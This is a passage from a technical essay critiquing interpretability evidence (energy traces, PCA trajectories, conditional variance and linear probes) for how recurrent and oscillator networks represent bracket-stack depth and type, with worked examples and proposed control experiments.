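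The condition on the input is strict. In two dimensions, any nonzero rotation moves every vector except zero, so a model can meet the condition only if it has no rotation or no input. In the bracket model's four dimensions, the rotation can leave every vector in a plane unmoved, but every input would have to lie in that plane. Adding the small rotation from the previous section to the single-vector example breaks the condition. A vector placed exactly in the direction of the pull then drifts 5.7° away, and its energy rises from −1 to −0.995.

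A second proof in the AKOrN paper allows the couplings to be matrices, provided that JΩ − ΩJ is positive semidefinite (roughly, that it has no negative direction). The diagonal entries of such a difference always add up to zero, so it meets the condition only if every entry is zero. The couplings and the rotation must therefore give the same result in whichever order they are applied. *Binding threshold units with artificial oscillatory neurons* (2025), which builds an associative memory from the same kind of oscillator, also requires technical conditions on the energy and the rotations.

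Both of Miyato and colleagues' proofs treat time as continuous, but the model updates in discrete steps and could overshoot. For a vector pointing in nearly the same direction as a constant pull, the energy rises if the step size times the length of the pull exceeds 2. The fast-slow model starts training with a step size of 0.1, so the pull would have to be longer than 20. Training then adjusts the step size, but overshooting is probably the least serious of the problems.

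### A useful number without a guarantee

When attention sets the couplings, they change with the state, and Miyato and colleagues say it is unclear whether the formula is still a proper energy. They tested a version with enforced symmetry on Sudoku. It solved 84.6% of puzzles like those in training and 1.4% of harder ones, even after they excluded a run that got stuck, while the unconstrained version solved 99.8% and 16.6%. They dropped the constraint, noting that the energy still fell fairly steadily without it.

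The final energy also helped select correct answers from the unconstrained model. With more updates at test time, this model solved 51.7% of the harder puzzles. Running it from 100 random starting states and keeping the answer with the lowest final energy raised this to 74.0%. The same procedure did not help a model trained without rotation, whose score fell from 49.6% to 46.8%.

This result makes it harder to justify the energy by the proof, because the model without rotation is closer to satisfying the conditions, yet its energy is the less informative of the two. Whether the energy is meaningful seems to be an empirical question that has to be settled for each trained network and task.

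### The formulas in the fast-slow model

Takashiro, Koyama and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking While Listening*, the first version of the fast-slow paper, define the scalar as

E = −½ Σ_i x_i·J(X, C)_i,

where J(X, C)_i is the whole output of the attention and feed-forward layers for vector i, before projection onto the sphere. The revised paper writes the state as Z and uses

E = −½ Σ_ij J_ij Z_i·Z_j − Σ_i C_i·Z_i,

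where the J_ij are attention weights.

The formulas give different results even in the simplest case. If J(X, C)_i were just the sum of the couplings plus the input, the first formula would count the input at half its proper weight. Suppose a vector starts at 90°, a neighbour fixed at 0° pulls it with strength 0.5, and an input at 180° pulls it with strength 0.8. The input is stronger, so the vector turns to 180°. Leaving out constant terms, the value of the revised formula falls from 0 to −0.3, while the value of the first formula rises from 0 to 0.1.

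The revised formula has a different gap, because it omits the learned "value" matrix that attention multiplies each vector by before passing it on in the model's update. If this matrix reversed every vector, two vectors with couplings of 0.5 would push each other from 90° apart to 180° apart. The scalar would then rise from −0.5 to 0, even though the model had applied its weights correctly.

Neither formula is a Lyapunov function for the trained model. Attention is asymmetric, since the weight from one token to another can differ from the weight in the other direction, and the weights change at every update. The model also has learned rotations, which may change the input, and a feed-forward network that transforms the pull before it reaches the vectors. In the first version's pseudocode, the input also passes through both the attention and the feed-forward network, so it doesn't act as the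 constant pull that the energy formula assumes. Takashiro and colleagues acknowledge that the scalar is a proper energy only under structural constraints, and they call it "energy-like". It is best read as a summary of how much the vectors agree with each other and with the input.

### The traces on a bracket string

Takashiro and colleagues plot this scalar for both layers over a 5-regular run, in which five brackets open, five close, and the pattern repeats. The network updates five times between one symbol and the next, so the plot shows how the scalar changes while the network processes each symbol as well as from symbol to symbol.

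In the first layer, the energy spikes when a bracket arrives, then settles at a level that depends on the bracket's type and on whether it opens or closes. The second layer's energy follows depth and is largely insensitive to bracket type. Takashiro and colleagues conclude that the second layer "abstracts away from token identity and operates at a higher structural level". They describe the traces in almost the same words in both versions of the paper, although the energy formula changed between versions. If they recomputed the traces, the pattern holds under both formulas.

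The evidence is one plotted run, with no measurement of how much of the variation in energy comes from depth or type, and no comparison with an untrained model or a failed training run. The analysis below uses the formula and the form of the test string to work out what such traces could show.

#### What the first layer has to remember

A spike followed by settling requires no memory. Even a true energy falls only while the input stays fixed, and here the input changes with every symbol. The single vector described earlier has reached 51.0° after five updates, with an energy of −0.999. If the next symbol pulls it towards 143.1°, the energy jumps to about +0.04 and then falls again as the vector turns. The vector retains almost no information about each symbol once the next one arrives, yet its energy trace has the same shape as the published one.

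The settled energy level can identify the symbol for an equally trivial reason. If the second pull had length 1.5 instead of 1, the energy would settle near −1.5. The encoder learns a separate set of vectors for each of the 60 brackets, and these are unlikely to all have the same length or fit the rest of the state equally well. The input term C_i·Z_i would then differ between brackets, so a type-dependent level may show only that the layer is receiving its input.

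"Bracket type" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the type of the bracket just read or of the bracket on top of the stack. The first is available from the input, while the second may have to come from memory. After `[(` both are round, but after `[()` the bracket just read is round and the top of the stack is square. Takashiro and colleagues relate the energy to the current symbol, but the plotted run may not distinguish the two meanings. Their example of a 2-regular run contains blocks such as `(())` and `{{}}`, each with a single type. If the 5-regular run was built in the same way, the bracket just read and the top of the stack have the same type at nine of every ten positions.

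Three easy measurements would help show where the type-dependence comes from. The first is to plot the two terms of the revised formula separately, to see how much of it comes from the input term. The second is to compute the trace for an untrained model, which should also show different levels for different brackets if the encoder's random vectors cause the difference. The third is to compare the energy after `[()` and after `{()`. The last two symbols are identical, so any difference must come from the bracket underneath.

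#### Why the second layer can't have discarded type

The classifier predicts the closing bracket only from the second layer's readout, so whenever the model predicts the correct bracket out of 30, the second layer's state must contain the type of the bracket on top of the stack. The claim that this layer abstracts away from bracket identity therefore can't be true of its state as a whole.

The energy doesn't identify the bracket type, but a layer's state could still hold it, because many different states share the same energy. For example, a layer could have three unit vectors with equal couplings and no input, two pointing one way and the third pointing the opposite way. The energy is the same whichever vector is the odd one out, so the choice of odd vector can store one of three types without affecting the energy. A readout could add vectors 1 and 2 and measure the length of the sum, which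 is 2 if they agree and 0 if one of them is the odd one out. Similar sums would distinguish the remaining cases.

So a flat trace is weak evidence that a variable is absent. The scalar can show that the layer's overall alignment varies with depth, which is a narrower conclusion than Takashiro and colleagues draw from it.

A link between alignment and depth would not be surprising in this architecture. An ordinary network can mark an empty place on the stack with zeros, as the hand-built slot networks do. AKOrN's vectors always have length 1, so a single vector can't represent the absence of something, and Miyato and colleagues expected it to do badly on memory tasks for this reason. If the fast-slow model stores depth, it has to do so in the directions of its vectors, which the energy summarizes.

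### Depth or the last few symbols

In a 5-regular run, depth is a function of position in a ten-step cycle. A network could therefore produce a trace that follows depth by responding to its recent inputs, without counting brackets. The second layer is well suited to this because its input is the queue of the first layer's last four readouts.

The table shows one cycle, with O for an opening bracket and C for a closing one. Depth here means depth above the brackets that open the run.

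| Position in cycle | Last four symbols | Openings among them | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CCCO | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | CCOO | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | COOO | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | OOOO | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | OOOO | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | OOOC | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | OOCC | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | OCCC | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | CCCC | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | CCCC | 0 | 0 |

At six of the ten positions, the pattern of the last four symbols determines the depth. At the other four, it narrows the depth to two neighbouring values. Predicting depth from these patterns alone, using the midpoint when two depths are possible, would explain about 96% of the variance in depth.

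Even a crude count, the number of opening brackets among the last four symbols, has a correlation of 0.94 with depth over the cycle. The second layer's energy could easily contain such a count, because the input term in the revised formula sums contributions from the four places in the queue. If a place contributes one amount when it holds the readout of an opening bracket and a different amount when it holds the readout of a closing one, the sum rises or falls with the number of opening brackets.

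A trace based on this count would be flat between the fourth and fifth openings and again between the fourth and fifth closings, whereas true depth changes at every symbol. One could check the plot for this difference, but a change at every symbol would not rule out a count of recent openings, because the number of openings among the last five symbols equals the depth at all ten positions. The first layer never resets, so its readout could retain some information about the previous symbol, which would extend the window to five.

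The model may still keep a record of depth. It has to at least distinguish an empty stack from a non-empty one, since the correct answer for an empty stack is a star, and its accuracy on random strings would be hard to explain if its output depended only on the last five symbols. But a 5-regular run is close to the worst choice for demonstrating a depth code, because recent symbols predict depth so well.

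#### A test with matched endings

A better test would use random strings that end in the same symbols but differ in depth. Exact matches are rare in a random sample with 60 different symbols, so constructing them is easier. One way is to add the same balanced ending, such as `(){}[]<>`, to many random prefixes with zero to four unclosed brackets. Each string then has the same depth as its prefix, and all the strings share their last eight symbols.

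If the second layer's energy still separates the depths, it reflects something the layer has carried across those eight symbols. Lengthening the ending would show how long the separation lasts. Prefixes of equal depth also differ in which types of bracket are still open, so the same strings would test whether the energy ignores type. Conversely, strings of equal depth with different endings should have similar energies if the energy depends on depth. With a few thousand strings, a regression could estimate how much of the energy's variation depth explains after accounting for the recent symbols.

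#### Whether the plotted run goes past depth five

The training strings were at most five levels deep, but a 5-regular run with even one bracket before its first cycle reaches depth six or more in every cycle. Takashiro and colleagues don't give the maximum depth of the run they plot.

If there were no initial brackets, the run stayed within the training depths, but the stack emptied every ten symbols, so the model never had to store anything for longer than that. If there were initial brackets, the peaks of the trace occur at depths that were absent from training. A regular trace there would suggest that the model extends its depth code to new levels. But a count of recent opening brackets would also give regular peaks, because it doesn't depend on how many brackets were open at the start.

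Plotting runs with different numbers of initial brackets would also help here, because the energy should shift with each additional bracket if it follows total depth, but not if it follows recent symbols.

### The same scalar in a navigation task

Takashiro and colleagues also trace the energy of an agent in DoorKey, a grid world where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only a 7 × 7 region. The first version of the paper describes fluctuations in the energy as reflecting the agent's level of "frustration", for example when its view changes beyond a certain threshold. The revised version drops this interpretation and reports that the energy changes around task-relevant events, including changes of view.

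The more modest wording is better because a change of view is a change of input, so we would expect the energy to jump for the same reason it spikes when a bracket arrives. Showing more than this would require comparing moments when the view changes by the same amount but only some of the changes matter for the task.

### Measuring speed instead

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, use a different scalar, which needs no symmetry and no special architecture. Hold the input constant and let F(h) be the state that follows h. The measure is

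q(h) = ½|F(h) − h|².

The scalar q is half the squared distance the state moves in one update. In continuous-time networks, the rate of change replaces F(h) − h. At a fixed point, q is zero. Where q is small but not zero, the state moves slowly, and these slow points can also shape what a network does.

To find these points, a researcher starts from many states that the network visits and adjusts each one to reduce q, while keeping the weights fixed. The eigenvalues at each point then describe the motion around it, as in the two-unit counting networks. The journal version, *Opening the black box* (2013), demonstrates the method on three trained networks: one that stores three bits, one that generates sine waves whose frequency depends on the input, and one that computes a two-point moving average. In each case, the fixed and slow points and the linear approximations around them were enough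 to infer the mechanism.

Unlike an energy, q can rise as the network runs. In the one-unit counter described earlier, each opening bracket halves the distance to the fixed point, which cuts q to a quarter, and each closing bracket doubles the distance, which quadruples q. Within a run of openings or closings, q tracks depth perfectly because the state is approaching or leaving a fixed point. A trace alone doesn't reveal this kind of mechanism, which the method is designed to find.

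For the fast-slow model, the most useful F would probably be the combined update for a complete pair such as `()`. The state h must then include everything the model carries forward: the states of both layers, the queue and the second layer's last readout. A 1-regular run with one repeated pair applies this F repeatedly, so q should be close to zero wherever the model can hold a bracket indefinitely. One could start from each of the 30 possible retained brackets and check how many have their own stable point. This would test whether the model's errors on very long runs come from bracket types that lack one.

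Rotation could complicate the search. If all the vectors rotated together and kept their relative directions, the state would keep changing, and q would stay well above zero even though the memory was intact. The pair term of the revised energy would stay constant as long as the attention weights did. A researcher could keep the rotation from inflating q by measuring q on the readout, provided the readout depends only on relative directions, or by subtracting the common rotation before comparing the two states.

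## Principal component analysis of hidden-state trajectories

While the energy reduces a hidden state to one number, a PCA plot keeps two or three, which is enough to draw the path the state takes as brackets open and close. Takashiro and colleagues use such plots as further evidence that the fast-slow model organises its states by bracket type and depth.

### From hidden states to a plot

For a network that reads brackets, the procedure has six steps:

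1. Freeze the network, run it on one or more strings, and record the hidden state h_t after each of the N symbols.
2. Compute the average state h̄ and subtract it from every h_t.
3. Compute the covariance matrix S = (1/N) Σ_t (h_t − h̄)(h_t − h̄)ᵀ.
4. Find the eigenvectors v_1, v_2, … of S, in descending order of their eigenvalues λ_1, λ_2, …. These eigenvectors are the components, and λ_k is the variance of the states along v_k.
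5. Project each state onto the first two or three components. Its coordinate on component k is v_k·(h_t − h̄).
6. Plot the points, colour them by depth or bracket type, use different markers for opening and closing brackets, and report the share of variance λ_k / Σ_j λ_j for each plotted component.

Analysts often skip the last part of step 6, although a plot that captures 90% of the variance supports much stronger conclusions than one that captures 9%.

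The result also depends on which states are recorded and how they are scaled. The components describe only the recorded sample, so strings that never go past depth two can't show how the network represents depth five. Rescaling every unit to the same variance beforehand changes the components. With the fast-slow model, the analyst must decide whether to record all five updates per symbol or only the last. The order of the states doesn't affect the components, because the covariance is the same for any order. The analyst adds the path in a plot afterwards by joining consecutive points.

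### Why the first component need not be the most important

Suppose a hidden state has two units. One holds the depth, and the other holds +1 if the last bracket was round and −1 if it was square. Over one cycle of a 5-regular run, the depth goes through 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. These values have a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 2.25. If both types are equally common at every depth, the type unit has a variance of 1. The first principal component is then depth, which accounts for 2.25 / 3.25 = 69% of the variance.

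If the network instead stores type as +2 and −2, the variance of the type unit rises to 4, and type becomes the first component, with 4 / 6.25 = 64% of the total variance. The hidden state holds the same information as before, and the output layer can compensate by halving one weight. The order of the components therefore reflects the scale of each code rather than its importance to the network.

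With 30 bracket types, PCA ranks depth first over an even wider range of conditions. Suppose each type has its own unit, with value a for that type and 0 otherwise. If all types are equally common, the type code has a total variance of 29a²/30, spread evenly over 29 directions with a²/30 each. Depth has a variance of 2.25 in a single direction, so it stays the first component until a² exceeds 67.5, when type accounts for 97% of the total variance. A plot with depth along its main axis could therefore come from a layer in which nearly all the variation encodes bracket type.

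A variable can also be spread over principal components that are far apart in rank. In Elman's 1991 network, depth appeared on the first and eleventh components.

### The fast-slow model's plots

The first version of the fast-slow paper shows the path of each layer's state over a 5-regular run of 2,560 symbols, or about 256 cycles. Colour marks bracket type in the first layer's plot and depth in the second layer's plot, where the states are arranged by depth and by whether the last bracket opened or closed. Takashiro and colleagues say the paths form a "crisp, spring-shaped manifold indexed by stack depth" that stays coherent throughout the run. They contrast this with the last layer of Mamba, whose states form a diffuse cloud in which the path often crosses itself.

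The different colour schemes make the two layers hard to compare. The first layer might also look organised by depth if its points were coloured by depth, and the second might show some grouping by type if its points were coloured by type. Plotting each layer in both colour schemes would show whether they do.

The contrast with Mamba has a different problem, which is that two or three components may cover very little of the variation in a Mamba layer's state. With the settings listed in the paper, that state has 512 × 64 = 32,768 entries. As in the example with 30 types, a network could keep an orderly record of the stack in directions that the plot omits. The diffuse cloud shows only that Mamba's largest variations don't line up neatly with depth.

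The revised version broadens the comparison by plotting the same 5-regular run for the different recurrent cores, standalone Mamba2 and the other baselines, with each model's mean out-of-distribution accuracy printed on its plot. It presents the plots as qualitative, though an appendix still says that the organised structure appears only in models that generalise. The comparison across cores is more informative than the one with the baselines, because only the core differs. If tidy paths consistently went with high accuracy across 13 cores, this would be reasonable evidence that the two are related.

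But the comparison relies on judging by eye how tidy each path is, with the accuracy printed next to it. The accuracy is also an average over seeds on 1-regular runs, while the path comes from a 5-regular run. Takashiro and colleagues don't report how much variance the plotted components explain in the text or captions of either version, and they give no numerical measure of how well the states are organised by depth. They could calculate, for example, the share of the state's total variance that depth explains in each core, and check whether it rises with accuracy.

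The meaning of the spring is also unclear. Each ten-symbol cycle may trace one coil, with the state drifting slowly from cycle to cycle. Alternatively, each symbol may trace a coil as the state jumps and settles over five updates, with the coils lying next to each other in order of depth. The phrase "indexed by stack depth" fits the second reading better, but the caption in the first version doesn't specify whether the plot includes the intermediate updates.

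The paper also applies PCA to the DoorKey navigation task. Over 30 episodes, the states cluster around events such as picking up the key, opening the door and reaching the goal, whatever route the agent took. This is better evidence than the PCA of one periodic string because it covers many episodes. However, as with the energy trace for this task, the clusters may partly reflect similar inputs.

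### Loops from a periodic string

A repeating input produces a repeating path in almost any network that settles into a regular response. The previous section showed that recent symbols nearly determine depth in a 5-regular run, so PCA can make a memory of those symbols look convincingly like a depth code.

Take a network that stores only the last four symbols, with +1 for an opening bracket (O) and −1 for a closing one (C). It ignores type and has no counter. Over one cycle, its first two components explain 52% and 34% of the variance, and the states have these coordinates:

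| Last four symbols | Depth | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCCO | 1 | −1.20 | 1.31 |
| CCOO | 2 | 0 | 1.85 |
| COOO | 3 | 1.20 | 1.31 |
| OOOO | 4 | 1.95 | 0 |
| OOOO | 5 | 1.95 | 0 |
| OOOC | 4 | 1.20 | −1.31 |
| OOCC | 3 | 0 | −1.85 |
| OCCC | 2 | −1.20 | −1.31 |
| CCCC | 1 | −1.95 | 0 |
| CCCC | 0 | −1.95 | 0 |

The points form a closed loop. The first component correlates with depth at 0.94, and the second is positive during the first three openings and negative during the first three closings. An analyst who coloured this plot by depth could easily describe it as organised by depth and by opening or closing, much as the fast-slow paper describes the second layer of its network.

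A slow drift would stretch the loop into a helix. Suppose a fifth unit increases by 0.002 per symbol, a thousandth of the change when a stored symbol flips from −1 to +1. Over 2,560 symbols it rises by 5.12. Its variance is then 2.18, compared with 2.09 for the loop's first component, so the drift would become the new first component. Over a long run, a tiny but steady change can therefore look like a major feature of the network.

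The four stored symbols are copies of one signal at different delays. Maxwell Shinn showed in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) that such signals produce oscillating components. Dyer and Kording explain in their commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), that the same happens with signals that merely vary smoothly in time or space. Plotting such components against each other often gives a shape that seems meaningful.

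The commentary also shows three datasets with different shapes but identical principal components: a single cloud of points, a set of separate clusters, and a line drawing of a dinosaur. PCA uses only the covariance of the data, so it can't distinguish datasets whose covariances match.

Dyer and Kording point to earlier work in which jPCA, a variant of PCA that looks for rotations, found rotations that did not exist. It could therefore mislead an analyst who suspects that a network rotates its state.

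Two controls would help interpret the fast-slow plots. The first is an untrained model, as for the energy traces, since a loop that appears there can't come from learning the task. The second is to compute the components from random bracket strings and then project the 5-regular run onto them. Recent symbols are less correlated in random strings. If they were independent, each component of the four-symbol memory would explain 25% of the variance, and the loop would no longer stand out. The matched endings in the previous section are still the most direct test of whether the state stores depth and not just the recent symbols.

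### Curves from random walks and from real stacks

PCA also produces smooth curves when the data have no pattern at all. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied paths in which every step is random:

x_t = x_(t−1) + ξ_t.

They were interested in how a network's weights move during training, but the mathematics applies to any sequence of vectors. In a space with far more dimensions than steps, random steps are almost perpendicular to each other. The squared distance between two points on the path is then proportional to the number of steps between them. From this regularity alone, they prove that for long walks component k explains a share

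6 / (π²k²)

of the variance, and that the path's coordinate on component k is proportional to cos(πkt/n), where n is the number of steps. The first component explains about 60% of the variance and the first two about 80%. Plotted against each other, the components give smooth figures known as Lissajous curves. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the predicted curves closely.

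A genuine stack can produce the same curves. In a slot code, each new bracket fills an empty slot and so moves the state in a new, perpendicular direction. If we ignore bracket type and let every open bracket switch on one more unit, the squared distance between two depths equals the difference between them, just as in the random walk. Over a 5-regular cycle, the first component is proportional to cos(πd/5), where d is the depth, and explains 62% of the variance. The second is proportional to cos(2πd/5) and explains 17%. With the sign of the first component chosen so that it rises with depth, the coordinates are:

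| Depth | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.02 | 0.54 |
| 1 | −0.83 | 0.17 |
| 2 | −0.32 | −0.44 |
| 3 | 0.32 | −0.44 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 1.02 | 0.54 |

These points lie on a parabola, with the second component high at depths 0 and 5 and low in the middle. The curvature comes from PCA, but an analyst might mistake it for a special signal for the turning points of the cycle. The network's underlying code has one unit for each level, all equally important, and no such signal.

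A curve ordered by depth is compatible with a slot code, but its shape is weak evidence for one. A stack differs from a random walk in that closing a bracket returns the state to where it was before the bracket opened. If the fast-slow model's states at each depth stay in the same place over 256 cycles, as the description of a coherent manifold suggests, a random walk can't explain them, because its states would keep moving away. A memory of recent symbols could still explain them, since a periodic string also returns that memory to the same states.

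A network that forgets quickly is less prone to the random-walk artefact. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein extend their analysis to walks in which a constant pull shrinks the distance from the origin by a fraction α at each step. With α = 0.1 and 2,560 steps, their formula gives variances for the first ten components that differ by only about 5%, so no single smooth curve dominates. A network that tracks brackets has to retain old information for a long time, so random drift is more likely to be misleading there.

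### Simple features and simplified models

Training, like the choice of strings, affects which variables take up the most variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), trained networks to compute several features of the same input, then compared how strongly the networks represented them. Simpler features and those learned earlier tended to take up more variance than more complex features or those learned later, even when the networks had learned all of them equally well.

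In a bracket network, whether the last symbol opened or closed a bracket is a simple feature. The type of the third bracket on the stack is more complex, because it depends on which earlier brackets have closed. If the same bias toward simple features holds here, we would expect the first components to reflect the last symbol more than the deeper brackets, even in a network that remembers the stack perfectly.

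The low-variance directions can matter a great deal on new strings. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers on Dyck languages and on code completion, then simplified them with methods such as dimensionality reduction and clustering. The simplified models' behaviour matched the originals' more closely on data like the training data than on tests of systematic generalisation. In some cases the simplified model failed to generalise where the original succeeded, and in others it generalised better.

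A high share of explained variance applies only to the kind of string the analyst used to compute the components. Suppose a network with a slot code has six slots, and the analyst uses strings with at most five open brackets. Five components then explain 100% of the variance in depth. A sixth open bracket moves the state in a direction perpendicular to all five, so depths five and six have the same coordinates after projection. A simplified network that kept only those five components would reproduce the original on the shallow strings but fail to represent the sixth bracket.

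### Measuring what a variable leaves unexplained

Instead of looking for depth in a plot, an analyst can measure how much the states vary when depth stays the same. For a variable c, the unexplained share is

Σ_t |h_t − h̄(c_t)|² / Σ_t |h_t − h̄|²,

where h̄(c) is the average of all states with that value of c. The share is 0 if the variable determines the state completely and 1 if knowing it doesn't help at all. The calculation uses every dimension of the hidden state, so nothing depends on which components fit in a plot.

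*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* applies this test to the transformer described in the first section. Each 192-symbol input contained a Dyck-1 string of 20 brackets scattered among random background symbols. The researchers grouped the hidden states first by the number of open brackets, then by the full sequence of brackets so far, and averaged the results over positions from the 7th to the 18th bracket.

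| Layer | Unexplained by the count | Unexplained by the full prefix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 2% |
| 1 | 81% | 3% |
| 2 | 73% | 3% |
| 3 | 58% | 3% |
| 4 | 66% | 3% |
| 5 | 63% | 4% |

Depth alone describes these states poorly in every layer. A finer grouping always leaves less variance unexplained, and with only a few states per group, the unexplained variance would automatically shrink towards zero. This shrinkage is unlikely to explain the result, because the analysis used 256 samples for each of its 64 bracket strings.

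Keeping the prefix may also help this transformer with its training task. The count determines which brackets are legal, but the network was trained to predict the actual next symbol in strings from a fixed training set. If that set contained only some of the 16,796 possible strings, the network could use the prefix to narrow down which string it was processing and predict the next bracket better. The result therefore doesn't show that a network will ignore a sufficient summary of the past. It also may not carry over from transformers to recurrent networks.

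The same study shows that a two-dimensional plot can look very different when labels guide the choice of directions. The researchers trained a linear projection from the final layer to two dimensions, together with a small classifier for each prefix length. After seven brackets, the projection separated all 35 possible prefixes, and the classifier identified them with 98.6% accuracy on validation data. Bracket counts alone would have distinguished only four groups. PCA would not necessarily choose these two directions, because it maximizes variance rather than separation between prefixes.

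Like PCA, the conditional-variance test depends on scale. In the two-unit example above, depth leaves 31% of the variance unexplained, and doubling the type code raises this to 64%, although the depth code hasn't changed. A large unexplained share shows that the state contains a lot besides depth, but it doesn't show that the state encodes depth poorly.

The choice of strings also affects PCA results. On a 5-regular run, depth would explain 60% of the variance of the four-symbol memory, even though that memory does not count brackets. An analyst should therefore control for recent symbols by using random strings or matched endings.

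Dyck-(30, 5) has 25 million possible stacks, too many to collect enough states for each, but an analyst could use a sample. For example, they could choose 200 stacks, reach each one through 100 different histories, and give all the strings the same balanced ending. If the hidden state records only the stack, states with the same stack should be nearly identical whatever the history. Large differences between them would mean that the network also keeps information about brackets that have already closed.

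### Predicting the geometry in advance

A plot of hidden states is more convincing if researchers derive its expected shape from theory before looking at the network. They can do this with belief states. A belief state is a list of probabilities, one for each state a hidden process might be in, given the symbols so far. If researchers generate the data from a known process, they can calculate the correct belief state after every symbol and test whether a linear map recovers it from the network's hidden states. Shai, Marzen and colleagues did this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). For one of their processes, the correct belief states form a fractal, and a linear projection of the trained transformer's states reproduced it.

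Smoothness or periodic input is unlikely to produce such an intricate shape, so this is much stronger evidence than finding a curve and interpreting it afterwards. The fitted map can still mislead if the hidden state has more dimensions than there are data points, because a linear map can then fit almost any target. The analyst has to test the map on new strings and compare its accuracy with that of a map fitted to shuffled targets.

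For bracket strings, the belief states give less useful predictions than the hand-built codes. The prefix determines the stack, so each belief state assigns probability 1 to one stack and 0 to all others. Every pair of different stacks is therefore equally far apart, and representing this geometry exactly would take millions of dimensions.

This example uses two bracket types, with one unit per type in each slot. The table compares the predicted squared distances from the stack `([`, with its top at the right, to `([(`, which has one more bracket, and to `[(`, which has the same brackets in the opposite order.

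| Code | Distance² from `([` to `([(` | Distance² from `([` to `[(` |
|---|---|---|
| Slots, bottom first | 1 | 4 |
| Slots, top first | 5 | 4 |
| Counter | 1 | 0 |
| Belief state | 2 | 2 |

A push moves the state only a little in the bottom-first code. In the top-first code, a push shifts every bracket, so it moves the state further than swapping the two original brackets would. An analyst could measure these distances in the full hidden state of a trained network, average them over many pairs of stacks, and see which pattern fits best.

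A trained network may stretch some directions and shrink others, which would change the distances between hidden states without changing the kind of code. Fitting a linear map from the hidden state to the predicted coordinates allows for this, because the map can rescale each direction. But this map can fit well even if the predicted code accounts for only a tiny part of the state's variance. Fitting a second map, from the predicted coordinates to the hidden state, measures how much of the state the code explains. The slot code is a good description of the whole hidden state only if both maps fit well.

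## Linear probes for the contents of the stack

The energy and the first principal components reflect whatever dominates the hidden state. With a probe, a researcher can instead choose the variable, such as the type of the third open bracket from the top. The researcher can then measure how long a weighted sum of the hidden units can still recover that type after the bracket opens.

Probing for type also avoids the main problem with the 5-regular runs, where the last few symbols nearly determine the depth. Bracket types are random, and nothing that follows an opening bracket reveals its type until it closes. If a probe identifies the types of still-open brackets from 500 symbols ago more often than chance, the network must have carried information about them since they opened.

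### One classifier for each position

Takashiro and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier for each of the top five stack positions. The classifier for position j scores the 30 bracket types as W_j h + b_j, where h is the hidden state. The researchers froze the network, fitted the classifiers on states from strings of 10 to 40 symbols, and tested them on strings of 2,560 symbols. Freezing the network makes this a cleaner test than the one by Bhattamishra and colleagues, whose classifiers influenced the LSTM's training.

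The plots show the results by bracket age, the number of symbols since the bracket opened. Here is what the classifiers must predict as a network reads `([{}]<`, with ages in parentheses.

| Symbol read | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | not scored | empty | empty |
| `[` | not scored | `(` (1) | empty |
| `{` | not scored | `[` (1) | `(` (2) |
| `}` | `[` (2) | `(` (3) | empty |
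| `]` | `(` (4) | empty | empty |
| `<` | not scored | `(` (5) | empty |

Takashiro and colleagues leave out brackets of age zero, which the network has just received as input. They also leave out empty positions, so the probes test for bracket type but not for stack depth. Chance accuracy is 1/30, or about 3.3%.

In the fast-slow model, all five stack positions stayed linearly readable. The baselines mostly kept only the top bracket, or lost the contents of the stack as the brackets aged. The paper plots the accuracies as curves but doesn't give the numbers in the text. The exact accuracies matter for claiming that the state holds the whole stack, because if each classifier were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would be right only 77% of the time.

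Probes of positions two to five are informative because the current answer depends only on position one. If a network later closes the lower brackets correctly, it must have stored them, so the probes add only that the stored brackets are linearly readable. The probes add more on a 1-regular run, where the model's accuracy doesn't show whether it still has the lower brackets. Probes alone don't show whether the model would use those brackets, so *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) combines probes with interventions.

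### What the age curves can show

Takashiro and colleagues describe the test strings as out-of-distribution in length, with at most five open brackets. The strings could be long random strings or 1-regular runs, and the choice affects what the curves show. If a random string opens and closes brackets with equal probability within the depth limit, only about one bottom bracket in 400 stays open for 100 more symbols, and about one in 60,000 for 200. Random strings would therefore provide almost no evidence about older brackets. A 1-regular run can include brackets of any age, but the model only has to hold them in place while one pair at a time opens and closes above them.

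If the strings were 1-regular runs, the curve for position one should also roughly match the model's own accuracy on the retained bracket, which is about 60% if the model always gets the newest bracket right. A much higher curve would mean that the state still contains brackets that the model's output layers fail to decode.

The baselines' results are harder to interpret. A transformer can retrieve earlier brackets through attention, so its current vector doesn't need to contain the second bracket on the stack. The hand-built LSTM of Hewitt and colleagues keeps its stack in the cell state, so a probe of its hidden state would find only the top bracket. The description of the probes refers to "frozen hidden states" but not to the LSTM's cell state or Mamba's much larger internal state.

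In the first version of the paper, every baseline except the transformer extrapolated reasonably well to long random strings. The LSTM and Mamba could hardly have done so if they had kept only the top bracket. At least at young ages, they probably stored the missing entries somewhere the probes didn't read.

A decline in accuracy with age could also mean either that the network has lost the bracket or that its state has drifted too far from the states in short strings for the old classifier to fit. Fitting new classifiers on states from long strings would distinguish these causes, because accuracy would recover only if the information were still there. The fast-slow model's classifiers kept working on strings 64 times as long as any they were fitted on, so the model both retained the types and kept them in much the same format.

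### Stacks deeper than in training

Takashiro and colleagues also tested depth separately from length. They kept the strings at 10 to 40 symbols but allowed up to ten open brackets at once, twice the maximum in training. They left the network's weights unchanged but retrained the classifiers on strings of depth up to ten, because strings of depth five have no brackets at stack positions six to ten. They report that the fast-slow model stayed "substantially more robust" than the baselines, and conclude that its stack-structured state transfers beyond the training depth.

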